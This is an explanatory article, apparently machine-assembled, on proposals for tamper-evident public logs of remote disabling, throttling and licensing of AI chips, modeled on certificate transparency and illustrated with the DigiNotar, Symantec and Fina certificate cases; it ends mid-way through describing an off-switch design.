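# Tamper-evident public logs of remote control over AI chips

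## Remote control of AI chips and why a public record is proposed

A tamper-evident public log of remote control over AI chips is a proposed safeguard in case governments or chip makers gain that control and misuse it. Several AI policy proposals would let an outside party disable the chips that train and run large AI models, slow them down, or refuse them permission to keep working, all over a network and long after the sale. The same power could be used to cripple a political or commercial rival. The safeguard would require every such act to appear in a record that anyone can read and nobody can rewrite unnoticed. It is modeled on certificate transparency, a system of public logs that exposes wrongly issued website certificates. Nobody appears to have published a complete design for chips. So far there is only a stated requirement and a set of components that engineers built for other purposes.

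### The chips and the means of controlling them

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to render images but which also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses "AI chips" to mean only high-end models made for data centers, not the processors in phones and home computers. Training a leading AI system often takes thousands of these chips, connected in a cluster that fills a large building and uses a great deal of power.

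The case for governing AI through its hardware is that big clusters are hard to hide, computing power is easy to measure, and a few companies dominate several steps of chip production. A seller can also refuse to hand over a chip, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and pass on. Export controls use that power to refuse once, at the border, and remote control would extend it over the chip's whole working life.

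A *governance action* is any remote act that reduces what a chip can do. The most severe is disabling the chip, which leaves the owner with the hardware, the building and the electricity contract but no computing. Throttling slows the chip down, and a 20 percent cut in speed extends a 100-day training run to 125 days. Because the chips in a large run constantly exchange results and wait for the slowest, throttling a small share can delay the rest. Throttling is also easy to mistake for an ordinary fault such as overheating or a bad software driver.

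An outside party can also control a chip through an *operating license*, a signed permission, limited in time or usage, that the chip needs to keep working. The issuer can revoke the license or decline to renew it, and in the second case the chip stops without anyone sending it a command. An export license, by contrast, permits a shipment and gives the government no control over the chip's operation after it arrives. Finally, an outside party could change the rules that the chip enforces, for instance by lowering the size of computation it will accept without prior approval.

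The *authorizer* is the party whose cryptographic key is used to issue licenses or sign governance actions. A chip maker is the obvious candidate, since makers already sign the firmware (the low-level software) that their chips accept. A government could hold the key itself or order the maker to use it, and an international body could hold it on behalf of several states. Sastry and colleagues use the word "policymaker" for all of these, including company executives and coalitions of governments, and describe them as "ideally legitimate" authorities. But a chip that checks a key cannot tell whether the person using it has legitimate authority. It would also accept orders from an official acting outside the law, an employee with a grievance or a thief who has copied the key.

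### Covert seizure

*Covert seizure* means using governance actions to take or keep power while hiding who acted, against whom, or why. It might require little, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose that a country requires every large AI cluster to renew its operating licenses monthly, and that one agency issues the renewals. After a cyberattack on the power grid, the president declares an emergency. An agency official loyal to the president drops one company from the next batch of renewals. That company runs the AI systems on which the main opposition party and several newspapers depend. At midnight its 40,000 chips stop working. The agency apologizes for a database fault and promises to repair it, but the repair takes five weeks, and a national election is held in the fourth week.

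The official sent no command to any chip, so the company's engineers will find no trace of one. They can establish that the licenses lapsed, but they can't tell from inside the data center whether a decision or a fault caused this. Other companies have no reason to ask questions because their chips work. If the official had chosen six small firms instead of one large one, each might have attributed the failure to bad luck.

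Similar disputes already arise over other remotely controlled equipment. In November 2026, SpaceX denied throttling the Starshield satellite network in Ukraine, while President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that curbs on it were hampering the country's drone defenses, according to a news roundup in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Without a record of the operator's commands, an outsider can hardly tell which account is right.

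A public log would be meant to stop the agency from hiding its refusal behind a cover story. The agency would have to either record the refusal or leave a gap in the log where outsiders would look for one. The log would not have restarted the company's chips, and it would help much less against a government that openly cuts off a rival and defends the act as lawful, because that government has nothing to hide.

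### The demand for disclosure

Early discussions of these proposals included concern about concentrated power. Sastry and colleagues list hardware-based remote enforcement as one of four ways to enforce rules through computing power, along with physical limits on networking between chips, shared control over risky training runs, and a looser category they call digital norm enforcement. They disagree among themselves about which of these mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. They warn that the mechanisms could lead to bad outcomes if policymakers design or implement them poorly, and they count the centralization and concentration of power among the risks of governing computing at all. Remote enforcement makes that risk acute because it works from a single point without the owner's consent, so it would be as useful to someone seizing power illegitimately as to a regulator.

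One recommended guardrail is that every control should come with substantive and procedural safeguards. Procedural safeguards, such as a hearing or a second signature, protect a chip's owner only if somebody finds out when officials skip them.

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, makes the clearest demand for disclosure. In *flexHEG*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, he sets out five criteria that hardware must meet to count as a flexHEG, or flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. He starts from the standard division of computer security into confidentiality (nobody can read your data), integrity (nobody can alter it) and availability (nobody can erase it or stop your computations), and divides control over the chip the same way.

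The owner should control confidentiality and integrity, while the authority controls availability. No authority should be able to use the chip to spy on the owner's work or interfere with the data, whatever firmware the chip later receives. To support this, the governance functions should run even on machines that can receive rules but have no outgoing connection, and so cannot leak anything. The authority should be able to block certain computations even if the owner resists with covert help from a foreign government, and a physical attack on the chip should leave the chip useless.

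The fourth criterion limits the considerable power this arrangement gives the authority. The hardware may reduce availability only under transparently disclosed policies, and the authority should have no "secret lever" for shutting down an owner's work. The fifth criterion is that the authority should be able to update policies quickly, perhaps every ten minutes, so that the mechanism can be used in an emergency. A quorum of parties should also be able to change its own membership, so that control could pass from one country to many without new hardware. Finally, updates should be able to rule out some future policies irreversibly.

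In the design Davidad sketches, a secure processor sits beside the main one or on the same piece of silicon. It receives signed rule sets from outside and blocks any code the rules do not allow. If sensors around the chip detect tampering, fuses destroy the keys that the memory needs. Davidad presents this as a specification, with an argument that it is feasible. He is confident that engineers can produce software without exploitable bugs, and cites HACMS, a program that the US defense research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017. He is less sure about protecting hardware from physical and electromagnetic attack.

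Under the disclosure criterion in the talk, policies must be authorized and public "to a certain extent", but material such as the test data for security evaluations can stay confidential. Davidad does not specify how anyone would enforce the criterion or who would check that the published policy is the one the chips received. A tamper-evident log, with chips that refuse any order missing from it, is one way to check this.

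The wording also leaves a loophole for covert seizure. An authority could publish a policy under which chips on its restricted list stop working, but keep the list secret. Closing the loophole would require disclosing individual acts as well as general rules. The pace of updates is also a practical difficulty. One every ten minutes makes 144 a day and more than 52,000 a year, far more than a court or legislature could read. Publishing them would protect owners only if somebody ran software to read the entries and raise the alarm.

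His provision for irreversible limits protects more strongly than a log where it applies, because there is no need to record an order that a chip can never accept. But a government that wants emergency powers will probably resist giving them up in advance, and a log would cover the powers it keeps.

### Location checks and remote disabling in December 2026

Chip tracking and kill switches are at very different stages, though news reports often treat them together. Commercial products exist for checking where a chip is, and a bill in Congress supports the practice, but remote disabling by a government is still mostly a proposal.

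The bill, the Chip Security Act, is a response to the smuggling of restricted American chips into China. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in the House on May 15, 2025 (Reuters, 2025). Few people now dispute that the smuggling happens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with his company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

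The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's broad definition, under which the mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify. Rehman objects that an owner who can predict an inspection can move the chips beforehand. The requirement applies only to exports and transfers abroad, so its text would not cover a domestic cluster like the one in the hypothetical case above.

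The option that has drawn the most attention is a ping, a signal the chip sends when it comes online. One way to locate the chip is to time these signals. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a trusted server sends a challenge and receives the chip's signed reply within one millisecond, the chip can be no more than 150 kilometers away. According to a November 12, 2026 MIT Technology Review report, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), pings are the hardest option to circumvent. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, found them the most cost-effective. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which is usually enough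 to identify the country a chip is in but far too coarse to identify the building.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the opposite. His account is the only evidence of that conversation, and he says Nvidia put nothing in writing. But the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia's recent conduct also weakens the claim that the mandates may be infeasible.

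In October 2026, MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia whether its Fleet Intelligence software could help prevent smuggling, and Nvidia declined to answer directly. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use the software to help prevent smuggling. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Nvidia reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, though Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no starting date for the requirement. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software maps a customer's chips around the world, monitors their health and cryptographically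 verifies their integrity. None of these functions stops a chip, and Nvidia's announcement describes the software as a means of verification, without mentioning a kill switch.

Congress may soon write location checks into law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that in July 2026 supporters moved to attach three export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. That bill nearly always passes, so it can carry measures that might stall alone. By mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version. On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a set of chip restrictions for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators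 expected to release the final text later that month.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the draft Chip Security Act avoids any suggestion of mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip's functions without due process. The draft postpones more invasive measures, such as throttling, until after a feasibility study and a review. If that prohibition survives into the final text, it would be a useful protection for owners. But like other procedural safeguards, it would not have given the company in the hypothetical case any evidence that someone had violated its right to due process.

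Before the Chip Security Act was introduced, Foster described to Reuters a plan to track chips and to prevent those without a proper license from booting up. The Act took up the tracking. Foster now intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require an operating license for advanced GPUs, which somebody would have to issue, and a check that the license is valid before the chip could connect.

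Such a license would also link the two technologies. A location check by itself sends information out from the chip and doesn't affect the owner's computing. Once license renewal depends on the result, a mistaken or falsified location report is enough to stop a cluster, and the official responsible for the shutdown can blame the measurement.

### Hashes, signatures and tamper evidence

A log meant to expose covert seizure needs protection against tampering by its own keeper, who may be the authorizer or may report to the authorizer. Two cryptographic tools provide most of that protection.

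A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. A hash function takes an input of any length, from one word to a whole library, and returns a string of fixed length; the widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits, or 64 characters in the usual notation. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. This lets a short string stand for an entire log. In the simplest scheme, each new summary is the hash of the previous summary joined to the new entry:

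*summary*ₙ = H(*summary*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *entry*ₙ)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". If the keeper later edits entry 5, summary 5 changes, and so does every summary after it. A journalist who wrote down summary 900 last spring can recompute it from the entries now on display and see that the two no longer match.

The signer of a message keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid *digital signature* on the message, and anyone with the public key can check it. A chip with the authorizer's public key built in can therefore reject forged orders. A large quantum computer could break most signature schemes in use today, so davidad wants chips to include hardware for quantum-resistant cryptography from the start.

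A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved an order's exact wording, but not who that person was or what else the key has signed. An authorizer could sign an order against a single cluster and send it only there, without anyone else knowing. Signatures therefore protect owners from impostors but not from secret orders by the authorizer, which is why a public record is also needed.

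Such a record can be *tamper-evident*, which means that others can tell if it has been altered. It cannot be *tamper-proof*, or impossible to alter, if it is stored on a computer that somebody else runs, because the operator can always wipe the disk. A tamper-evident record works like the foil seal under the cap of a medicine bottle, which anyone can break but the buyer will see is broken.

This protection depends on outsiders. An altered entry is detected only if someone has kept an earlier summary of the log and compares it with the current log. An operator who shows one version to the public and another to the chips could pass every check that readers make without comparing versions. A hash also doesn't ensure that an entry is true. If an official records a deliberate shutdown as a database fault, the log permanently preserves that false entry, which can help an investigator later but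 doesn't help the chips' owner during the shutdown. Browser makers and website operators faced much the same problem with the companies that vouch for websites' identities, and they adopted certificate transparency to solve it.

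## How certificate transparency works and what it has caught

### Certificate authorities and the DigiNotar breach

When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a website, the site presents a *certificate*, a signed statement that a public key belongs to that web address. The signer is a *certificate authority*, a company or public agency that is supposed to check that whoever requests the certificate controls the address. Each browser or operating system comes with a list of trusted authorities. Any authority on the list can vouch for any site, so one careless authority can put the users of every site at risk. Someone who obtains a false certificate for a mail service and can intercept a user's traffic can pose as the service and read whatever the user sends.

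In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority with about 50 employees, and issued 531 false certificates, including one that covered every google.com address, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security*. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reports in *Analysis of ‘Operation Black Tulip’* that the attack began in mid-June and that somebody used the false certificates for two months to eavesdrop on people in Iran. The security firm Fox-IT investigated and identified about 300,000 internet addresses that had sent requests to google.com, 99 percent of them in Iran (International Business Times' *DigiNotar Hackers Used 'Advanced Tools' for Intrusion, Report Says*).

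DigiNotar detected the intrusion on July 19, but the false Google certificate stayed valid until late August, when a Gmail user in Iran asked in public about a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome gave the warning because it had a list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's own sites. Most other site owners had no comparable way to learn about a false certificate. DigiNotar's internal records were little help, because someone had deleted parts of the log files that would have shown how the intruder made the certificates. The Dutch government took over DigiNotar's systems on September 3, and the company went bankrupt later that month.

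The breach motivated certificate transparency, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Three Google engineers, Laurie, Langley and Kasper, set out the protocol in *Certificate Transparency* (RFC 6962), published in 2013 through the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. Every certificate is meant to go into public logs, where the owner of an address can find any that they did not request. The logs do not prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, revised the protocol in 2021, but the logs that browsers rely on still follow the 2013 design or a newer interface built on it.

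### Submission and the merge delay

An authority that wants to issue a certificate first sends the log a *precertificate*, which contains everything the final certificate will contain, plus a deliberate flaw that makes browsers reject it. The authority also sends the chain of certificates linking its own key to one the log operator recognizes. The chain keeps out spam and prevents the authority from escaping blame later. Under the rules of Laurie and colleagues, wrongly signing a precertificate counts as seriously as wrongly issuing the certificate, even if the authority never issues the certificate.

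The log operator immediately returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period called the *maximum merge delay*. This is usually 24 hours, as Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues note in *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017). The authority puts the promise inside the finished certificate. A browser that later receives the certificate checks the operator's signature on the promise without contacting the log.

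The merge delay lets certificate authorities issue certificates without waiting for the operator to update the log, but it also creates a period in which a false certificate works and no monitor can see it. Under the 2013 protocol, this period could last at most one merge delay. In version 2.0, Laurie and colleagues raised the maximum to two, because an operator may also hand out a summary of the log that is up to one merge delay old. The merge delay is usually 24 hours, so an attacker can have up to two days. If a log of chip shutdowns had the same delay, engineers at a company whose chips had been shut down could spend those two days looking for a hardware fault.

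Before the delay runs out, the operator appends the waiting entries and signs a new summary of the whole log. This *signed tree head* contains the time, the number of entries and a 32-byte hash.

### Inclusion proofs and consistency proofs

Certificate transparency uses a *Merkle tree*, in which the operator hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, until one hash remains. A simple chain of summaries would also expose tampering, but checking it would be slow. To confirm that entry 5 belongs to a chain of a billion entries, a reader would have to hash almost the entire log again.

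Take a log with eight entries. The operator hashes each entry separately to get eight leaf hashes, *a* to *h*. Joining *a* to *b* and hashing the result gives *ab*, and so on up to the root, which is the hash in the signed tree head:

```
                    root
             /                \
         abcd                  efgh
        /    \                /    \
      ab      cd            ef      gh
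     /  \    /  \          /  \    /  \
    a    b  c    d        e    f  g    h
```

Suppose that a site owner wants proof that the log contains the sixth entry. She has the entry, so she can calculate *f* herself. The operator sends her three hashes, *e*, *gh* and *abcd*, and she works upward:

*ef* = SHA-256(*e* ‖ *f*)
*efgh* = SHA-256(*ef* ‖ *gh*)
*root* = SHA-256(*abcd* ‖ *efgh*)

The real calculation also puts one marker byte in front of entries and a different one in front of pairs of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. If her result matches the root in the signed tree head, the entry is in the log. An operator who had left the entry out could not in practice find substitute hashes that lead to the same root.

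Those three hashes are the *inclusion proof*. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 2³⁰ entries, about a billion, needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes, about as much as a paragraph of plain text.

A *consistency proof* compares two versions of the log. If a monitor saved the tree head when the log had six entries, the root it saved was the hash of *abcd* joined to *ef*. When the log has eight entries, the operator sends *abcd*, *ef* and *gh*. The monitor recalculates the old root from *abcd* and *ef*, and calculates the new root from all three. If the operator had altered the third entry in the meantime, *abcd* would have changed, and no single value of *abcd* could produce both roots. For a billion entries, the proof needs at most 31 hashes.

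Neither proof helps anyone find an entry they don't already know about. The tree stores entries in order of arrival, so proving what the log holds about one site means going through all of it (Hicks 2023, *SoK*). *Monitors* do this. A monitor fetches the latest tree head, checks the signature, downloads the new entries, confirms that they produce the stated root, and searches them for the addresses it watches.

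*Auditors* check the log operators instead, for example by asking for an inclusion proof for each promise they come across. Eskandarian and colleagues point out that an auditor who catches an operator deleting an entry has irrefutable evidence, because the operator signed both versions. They contrast this with a monitor who finds a suspicious certificate but cannot prove from the log that it is false, because the log doesn't record whether the site's owner asked for it. Similarly, a log of governance actions could prove that the authorizer ordered a shutdown, but a court or an inspector would still have to decide whether the order was justified.

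### Split views, gossip and witnesses

Both proofs start from a tree head, and they protect the public only if everyone has the same tree head. An operator can defeat them by keeping two trees. It shows one victim's browser a tree that includes a false certificate for a mail service, and shows everyone else a tree without it. Each tree is internally consistent, so all the proofs succeed, and the mail service's monitor never sees the certificate. This is called a *split view*, and an agency that ran its own log could use the same trick on chips.

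The 2013 protocol relied on *gossip* to prevent this. Readers of a log were to exchange tree heads with one another, and two conflicting heads signed by the log's operator would prove misconduct. Laurie and colleagues wrote that violations would be "promptly and publicly detectable" but left the method of exchange to a later document. Version 2.0, published eight years later, still does not define one. It calls gossip an active area of research and says that users must treat each log as "a trusted third party", although the logs were meant to make such trust unnecessary.

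Gossip has proved difficult partly because of privacy. A browser that queries the log for a particular certificate reveals which site its user has visited. Eskandarian and colleagues designed a cryptographic proof that a promised entry is missing from a log, which doesn't reveal the entry. The proof takes about five seconds to generate and is about 330 kilobytes in size. Such proofs don't help a victim whose entire connection runs through the attacker's network, because the victim may never reach anyone with the other version of the log.

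*Witnesses* remove the need for readers to find each other. A witness is an independent party that receives each new tree head from the operator along with a consistency proof, and countersigns the head only if it extends the last one the witness signed. Readers then reject any tree head without enough countersignatures. Witnessing takes little work because the witness stores one tree head per log and never reads the entries, as Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains. A witness could therefore do its job correctly and still countersign a log full of unlawful shutdown orders.

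Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* considers a rule under which software accepts a tree head with any 3 of 10 witness signatures. An operator could show one version of the log to three witnesses and another to a different three, and all six would sign honestly. Monitors can rule this out by requiring 8 of the 10 signatures, because any group of 8 shares at least one witness with any group of 3 (8 + 3 > 10), and an honest witness won't sign both versions. Valsorda's own server, which hands out encryption keys, requires 2 of 3 signatures. Any two pairs of the three witnesses overlap, so showing two versions would require at least one dishonest witness.

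### Deployment in 2026

Browsers check that a website certificate carries promises from logs to include it, but they do not yet check inclusion proofs or witness signatures. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from two logs for a certificate valid for 180 days or less, and from three for a longer-lived one. At least two of the logs must have different operators, so an authority that wants to hide a certificate has to corrupt both. Until April 2022, one of the logs had to be Google's own, according to O'Brien (2022), *Chrome CT Policy Update*.

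Google Chrome stops requiring certificates to be logged if it has not received a fresh list of approved logs for 70 days, so that an outdated browser doesn't lock its user out of the web. A chip with the same exception would carry out unlogged orders after 70 days without an update.

For years the rule also applied only to certificates, not to the authorities that issued them. An authority could issue an unlogged certificate, but it would not work in Chrome. In 2026, Chrome's root program, which decides which authorities the browser trusts, gave them until June 15 to start logging every precertificate and final certificate, according to DigiCert (2026), one of the largest authorities.

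Google also monitors the logs. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes near-real-time checks that each log is available 99 percent of the time and that its proofs are always correct. Chrome's security engineers take turns handling the alerts and aim to respond within 24 hours. Some Chrome browsers also spot-check whether log operators have kept their promises, a feature that the security company Hardenize described as it was being introduced.

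The logs have been moving to a new design, mainly because of cost. According to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025), Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, now issues more certificates in a day than existed worldwide in 2013. Each six-month portion of its older logs needed a database of 7 to 10 terabytes, and the annual bill was approaching seven figures. Monitors that tried to download everything overloaded the databases, and download limits slowed the monitors down. Important logs had also missed their merge deadline in several incidents.

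The newer *static* logs, which Valsorda proposed in 2023, publish the tree as ordinary files of 256 hashes or entries each. Any web server can host these files without computing a separate answer to each request. The operator also adds each entry to the tree before replying to the authority, so by the time it promises to include an entry, it has already done so. Chrome allows static logs a merge delay of at most one minute, according to *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*. This nearly eliminates the two-day gap in the original design, and a log for chips would have no reason to reintroduce it.

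In November 2025, DeBlasio (2025, *Discussion*) proposed on behalf of the Chrome team to drop the requirement that certificates have a promise from at least one old-style log. By then, three operators had approved static logs, and many major monitors could read them. Chrome's policy no longer contains the requirement, and Let's Encrypt scheduled its old logs to shut down on February 28, 2026.

A more radical change is due in 2027. Signatures that can resist quantum computers are much larger than today's, and a certificate carries several. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes Merkle Tree Certificates, with which an authority signs one tree head for potentially millions of certificates. The website then sends the browser a short proof that its certificate is in the tree. An authority could no longer issue a valid certificate without logging it first,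 because the log entry makes the certificate valid. Google and Cloudflare are testing the system on live traffic. Google plans to begin public use in the first quarter of 2027 and set up a program for more authorities in the third. This is the most useful precedent for AI chips, because an operating license built this way would be valid only if it were logged.

Witness networks are less mature. One project has placed 15 dedicated witness devices with trusted custodians around the world, all backed by a single team at Google. That team also runs witnesses on ordinary servers, but Transparency.dev lists only test and staging versions, with the production version still in preparation. IPng, an independent operator, is also still building its production witness, according to its *Certificate Transparency*. Software for running certificate logs can now publish tree heads that witnesses have countersigned,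 according to Transparency.dev's *Releases*. A government that wanted a witnessed log of chip shutdowns could therefore find working code, but it would have to recruit most of the witnesses itself.

### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

Symantec, an American security company that held about 17 percent of the certificate market at the end of 2016, was the largest authority that the logs helped bring down. On September 14, 2015, its Thawte brand signed a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google's engineers found it in the public logs within days. Symantec said employees had created it during internal testing, and fired them.

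In its first audit, Symantec found 23 test certificates that it had issued without the site owners' knowledge. Google searched the logs and quickly found others. Symantec checked again and found 164 certificates for 76 real domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Without the logs, outsiders would have had little reason to doubt the figure of 23. Google then required Symantec to log all its certificates from June 2016, nearly two years before it required the same of every certificate authority.

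In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitoring company SSLMate, found another batch of improper Symantec certificates in the logs. Google's Chrome team announced in March that the resulting inquiry had grown from 127 certificates to at least 30,000, which partner companies had issued over several years without adequate supervision. Symantec called this exaggerated and said only the 127 were improper. The logs could not settle the dispute because they don't record how carefully the partners checked each applicant.

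The browser makers phased out trust in Symantec's certificates anyway. In April 2018 Chrome began rejecting those issued before June 2016, when Google had begun requiring the company to log every certificate. In October 2018 it rejected the remaining certificates from Symantec's old systems, and Firefox followed a similar plan. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert. The response took three years from the google.com discovery, largely because a sudden ban would have broken a sizable part of the web.

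### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Fina, a Croatian financial agency, is a far smaller authority. It had about 201 unexpired certificates in September 2025, less than 0.00002 percent of the total, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk. Between February 2024 and August 2025, it issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up websites. An impostor with one of these certificates could have seen which sites people visited and sent them to false ones.

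All twelve certificates appeared in the public logs, but nobody raised the alarm until September 1, 2025, more than eighteen months after the first was issued. By then Fina had revoked nine of them, some within minutes and others after several weeks. Fina told Cloudflare that staff had entered the wrong address while testing, and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify that the keys had been destroyed, but it found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

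Cloudflare runs certificate logs and sells a monitoring service that warns customers about false certificates, yet it missed the ones issued for its own address. Cloudflare gave three reasons. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. It had too many legitimate certificates for staff to review every new one by hand, and it had not built adequate filters. It had also left alerts switched off for some of its domains because they were so noisy. Even after a Hacker News post made the problem public, Cloudflare's staff misrouted two direct reports, and the company began to investigate only on September 3, when somebody wrote to a public mailing list.

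Cloudflare notified Fina and Microsoft at 12:16 that day. Microsoft, whose Windows system trusted Fina, reported at 21:27 that it was blocking the certificates, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning. Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android had never trusted Fina by default, so their users were not at risk.

The discovery also depended partly on luck. Most of the software that connects to 1.1.1.1 does not require certificates to be logged, so the certificates would have worked just as well with that software if Fina had not logged them. Fina's explanation came close to treating the logging as part of the accident. Cloudflare replied that logging test certificates is not an error and that Fina's mistake was signing them.

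### Who noticed and who punished

Logging certificates, noticing bad ones and punishing the issuer are separate jobs, and the outcome of each case depended on who did them. There was no public log for the DigiNotar certificates, which were discovered by chance when a browser warned one user. Google was a victim in the Symantec case and read the logs diligently, so it noticed the certificates within days, but punishing Symantec took years. Fina's certificates were public almost from the start, but the intended reader overlooked them for a year and a half.

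Monitoring the logs costs money. SSLMate keeps a 51-terabyte database of the contents of every certificate log, according to Ayer's website, agwa.name. Website owners can pay such a company or use a free search service. Logs for chips would probably have far fewer entries, but also far fewer people with a reason to read them, and the firms most at risk might be too small to monitor them.

The protocol sets no penalty for issuing a false certificate. Laurie and colleagues wrote only that a site owner who finds one can use "existing business mechanisms". In practice, browser makers imposed the penalty. They control the lists of trusted authorities, and an authority that browsers reject has no usable certificates to sell. Browser makers can use that power because dozens of authorities compete, so a website that loses one can get a certificate from another.

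A chip that accepts licenses from only one authorizer offers no such alternative. If the chip maker stopped trusting that authorizer's key, every chip that depends on the key would stop working when its license ran out, which would hurt owners more than the original abuse. It is also unclear who would fill the browser makers' role. The chip maker is the nearest equivalent, but it may be the authorizer itself, or it may take orders from the government whose conduct is in question.

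Research on transparency in government gives further reason for caution. Hicks cites a study by Ferry and Eckersley of English local authorities, which had to publish their data after the government abolished formal audits. Accountability weakened because citizens had neither the time nor the context to do the auditors' work. The study also found that publication can help where official audits are corrupt, because it lets outsiders bypass them. Covert seizure would be such a case, so publication could help if some of those outsiders are strong enough to act on what they find.

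### Revocation Transparency

Certificate transparency logs record when a certificate is issued but not when it is revoked. An authority revokes a certificate by adding it to a separate list or by reporting it as revoked when software checks its status. Microsoft blocked the Fina certificates through an update to its customers' computers, and no certificate log had to record the block. This omission does limited harm on the web, where the main danger is a certificate that should never have been issued. It would matter more for AI chips, where the danger is that somebody wrongly takes back permission.

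Ben Laurie and Emilia Kasper, two of the engineers behind the original protocol, addressed the omission in a short 2012 proposal, *Revocation Transparency*. They wanted anyone to be able to check whether a certificate was revoked and to hold the authority to its answer. An ordinary log is badly suited to this because it lists entries in order of arrival. It can prove that a revocation is present, but a browser needs to know that no revocation exists, and would have to read the whole log to confirm that.

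Their solution was a *sparse Merkle tree*, in which every possible certificate has a fixed place. The bits of the certificate's SHA-256 hash give the path down from the top of the tree, with 0 for left and 1 for right. After 256 steps, the path ends at a leaf that belongs only to that certificate. The leaf holds a 1 if the authority has revoked the certificate and a 0 if it has not. A proof for the leaf works like the inclusion proof above, and it can show equally well that a certificate has been revoked or that it has not.

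Such a tree has 2²⁵⁶ leaves, far more than any computer could store, but nearly all of them hold a 0. Empty branches of the same height all have the same hash, so 256 values, calculated once, cover every empty branch. If the authority has revoked a million certificates, a typical path shares its first 20 or so steps with the paths to other revoked certificates, and after that every neighboring branch is empty. The proof needs only the hashes for those 20 or so steps, about 640 bytes, and the reader's software can fill in the rest.

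The drawback of sorting revocations by content is that new ones land throughout the tree instead of at its right-hand edge, so the short consistency proof no longer works. Hicks describes the same trade-off in other logs sorted by content, where lookups are efficient but showing that nothing has disappeared requires a proof that grows in proportion to the log. Someone would have to track every change to be sure that an authority had not revoked a certificate and quietly restored it a day later. A log of chip shutdowns would face this problem too, because an attacker may need only a brief outage at the right moment.

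Browser makers never adopted the proposal and instead compile their own lists of revoked certificates, which they send out with updates. The proposed tree would not have recorded a certificate expiring without a replacement, because it covers only certificates that an authority has issued and then revoked. An authority that refuses to renew a website's certificate adds nothing to any log, so a monitor would see only that an expected entry was missing.

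## Deciding what the log must record

A log that listed only who ordered which chips to stop, and when, would miss the most important case, which is a withheld license. The strongest off-switch designs rely on withheld licenses alone.

### An off-switch that depends on permission

According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, the most detailed design for a hardware off-switch is the one in Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits called *security blocks* across each chip. A block performs some simple task that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops performing it when its permission runs out. The process works as follows:

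1. When the chip powers on, each block sets a counter, its *usage allowance*, to zero and blocks its task.
2. The block generates a *nonce*, a random 128-bit number that it will use only once.
3. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks and sends them to the authorizer, probably through the owner.
4. If the authorizer approves, it signs a license for each nonce with its private key and sends the licenses back.
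5. Each block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits. If the license is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
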